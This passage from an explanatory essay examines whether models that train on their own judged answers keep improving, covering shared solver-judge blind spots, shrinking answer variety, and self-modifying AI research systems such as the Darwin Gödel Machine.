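The best reason to expect compounding is that stronger solvers tend to be stronger judges. Training that makes a model better at algebra may also make it better at spotting faulty algebra. But most of the evidence compares different models, and a larger model may have both skills because of its size or pretraining, so a model that has sharpened its answers may not have improved as much at judging.

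Progress can also make new problems solvable. In the five-step example, a model that practised on short tasks could eventually solve longer ones often enough to give its judge some right answers to choose from. If developers keep supplying harder problems, each round could prepare the model for the next, provided that the judge can handle the harder problems too, which it apparently couldn't in the knights-and-knaves experiment.

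Gains are less likely to compound when the model has the same blind spots as a solver and as a judge. If it misapplies a theorem when solving and approves the misuse when judging, each round of training will reward the error again.

Falling variety is a separate obstacle that even a perfect judge could not overcome. In the imagined benchmark, a perfect judge with 100 samples per problem could find a right answer to 80 problems before training. After the training that made the model more consistent but less varied, the judge could find one for only 60. The model's score had risen by 16 points, but the next round of training would have right answers to fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found that training real models also raised their scores but left more problems with no correct samples. Raising the temperature to restore variety recovered only part of the loss.

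Developers can counter this to some extent, for example by sampling from earlier versions of the model or using new problems in each round. It is still unclear whether such measures could keep the gains from fading. The evidence so far suggests that the gains level off, but it comes mostly from short experiments on small models, and few of them included a serious effort to improve the judge along with the model.

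### AI systems that do AI research

People also use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems that do AI research. A system might propose a change to a training method, run an experiment and keep the change if the resulting model does better. The system may not know beforehand whether a new method will work, but the experiment provides evidence. The data-processing inequality does not limit such a system, because each result adds new information. In their survey, Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish data that a model generates from itself from data that it gets by running code or acting in a simulator.

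*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own agents, tests each modification and keeps an archive of different versions to build on. Judging still matters here, since someone or something has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the tests have to measure the right thing. The survey adds that the best current agent may not be the one that produces the strongest successors. But these systems could keep improving even if training on a model's own verdicts always levelled off, and their success would not show that a model can improve by judging its own answers.
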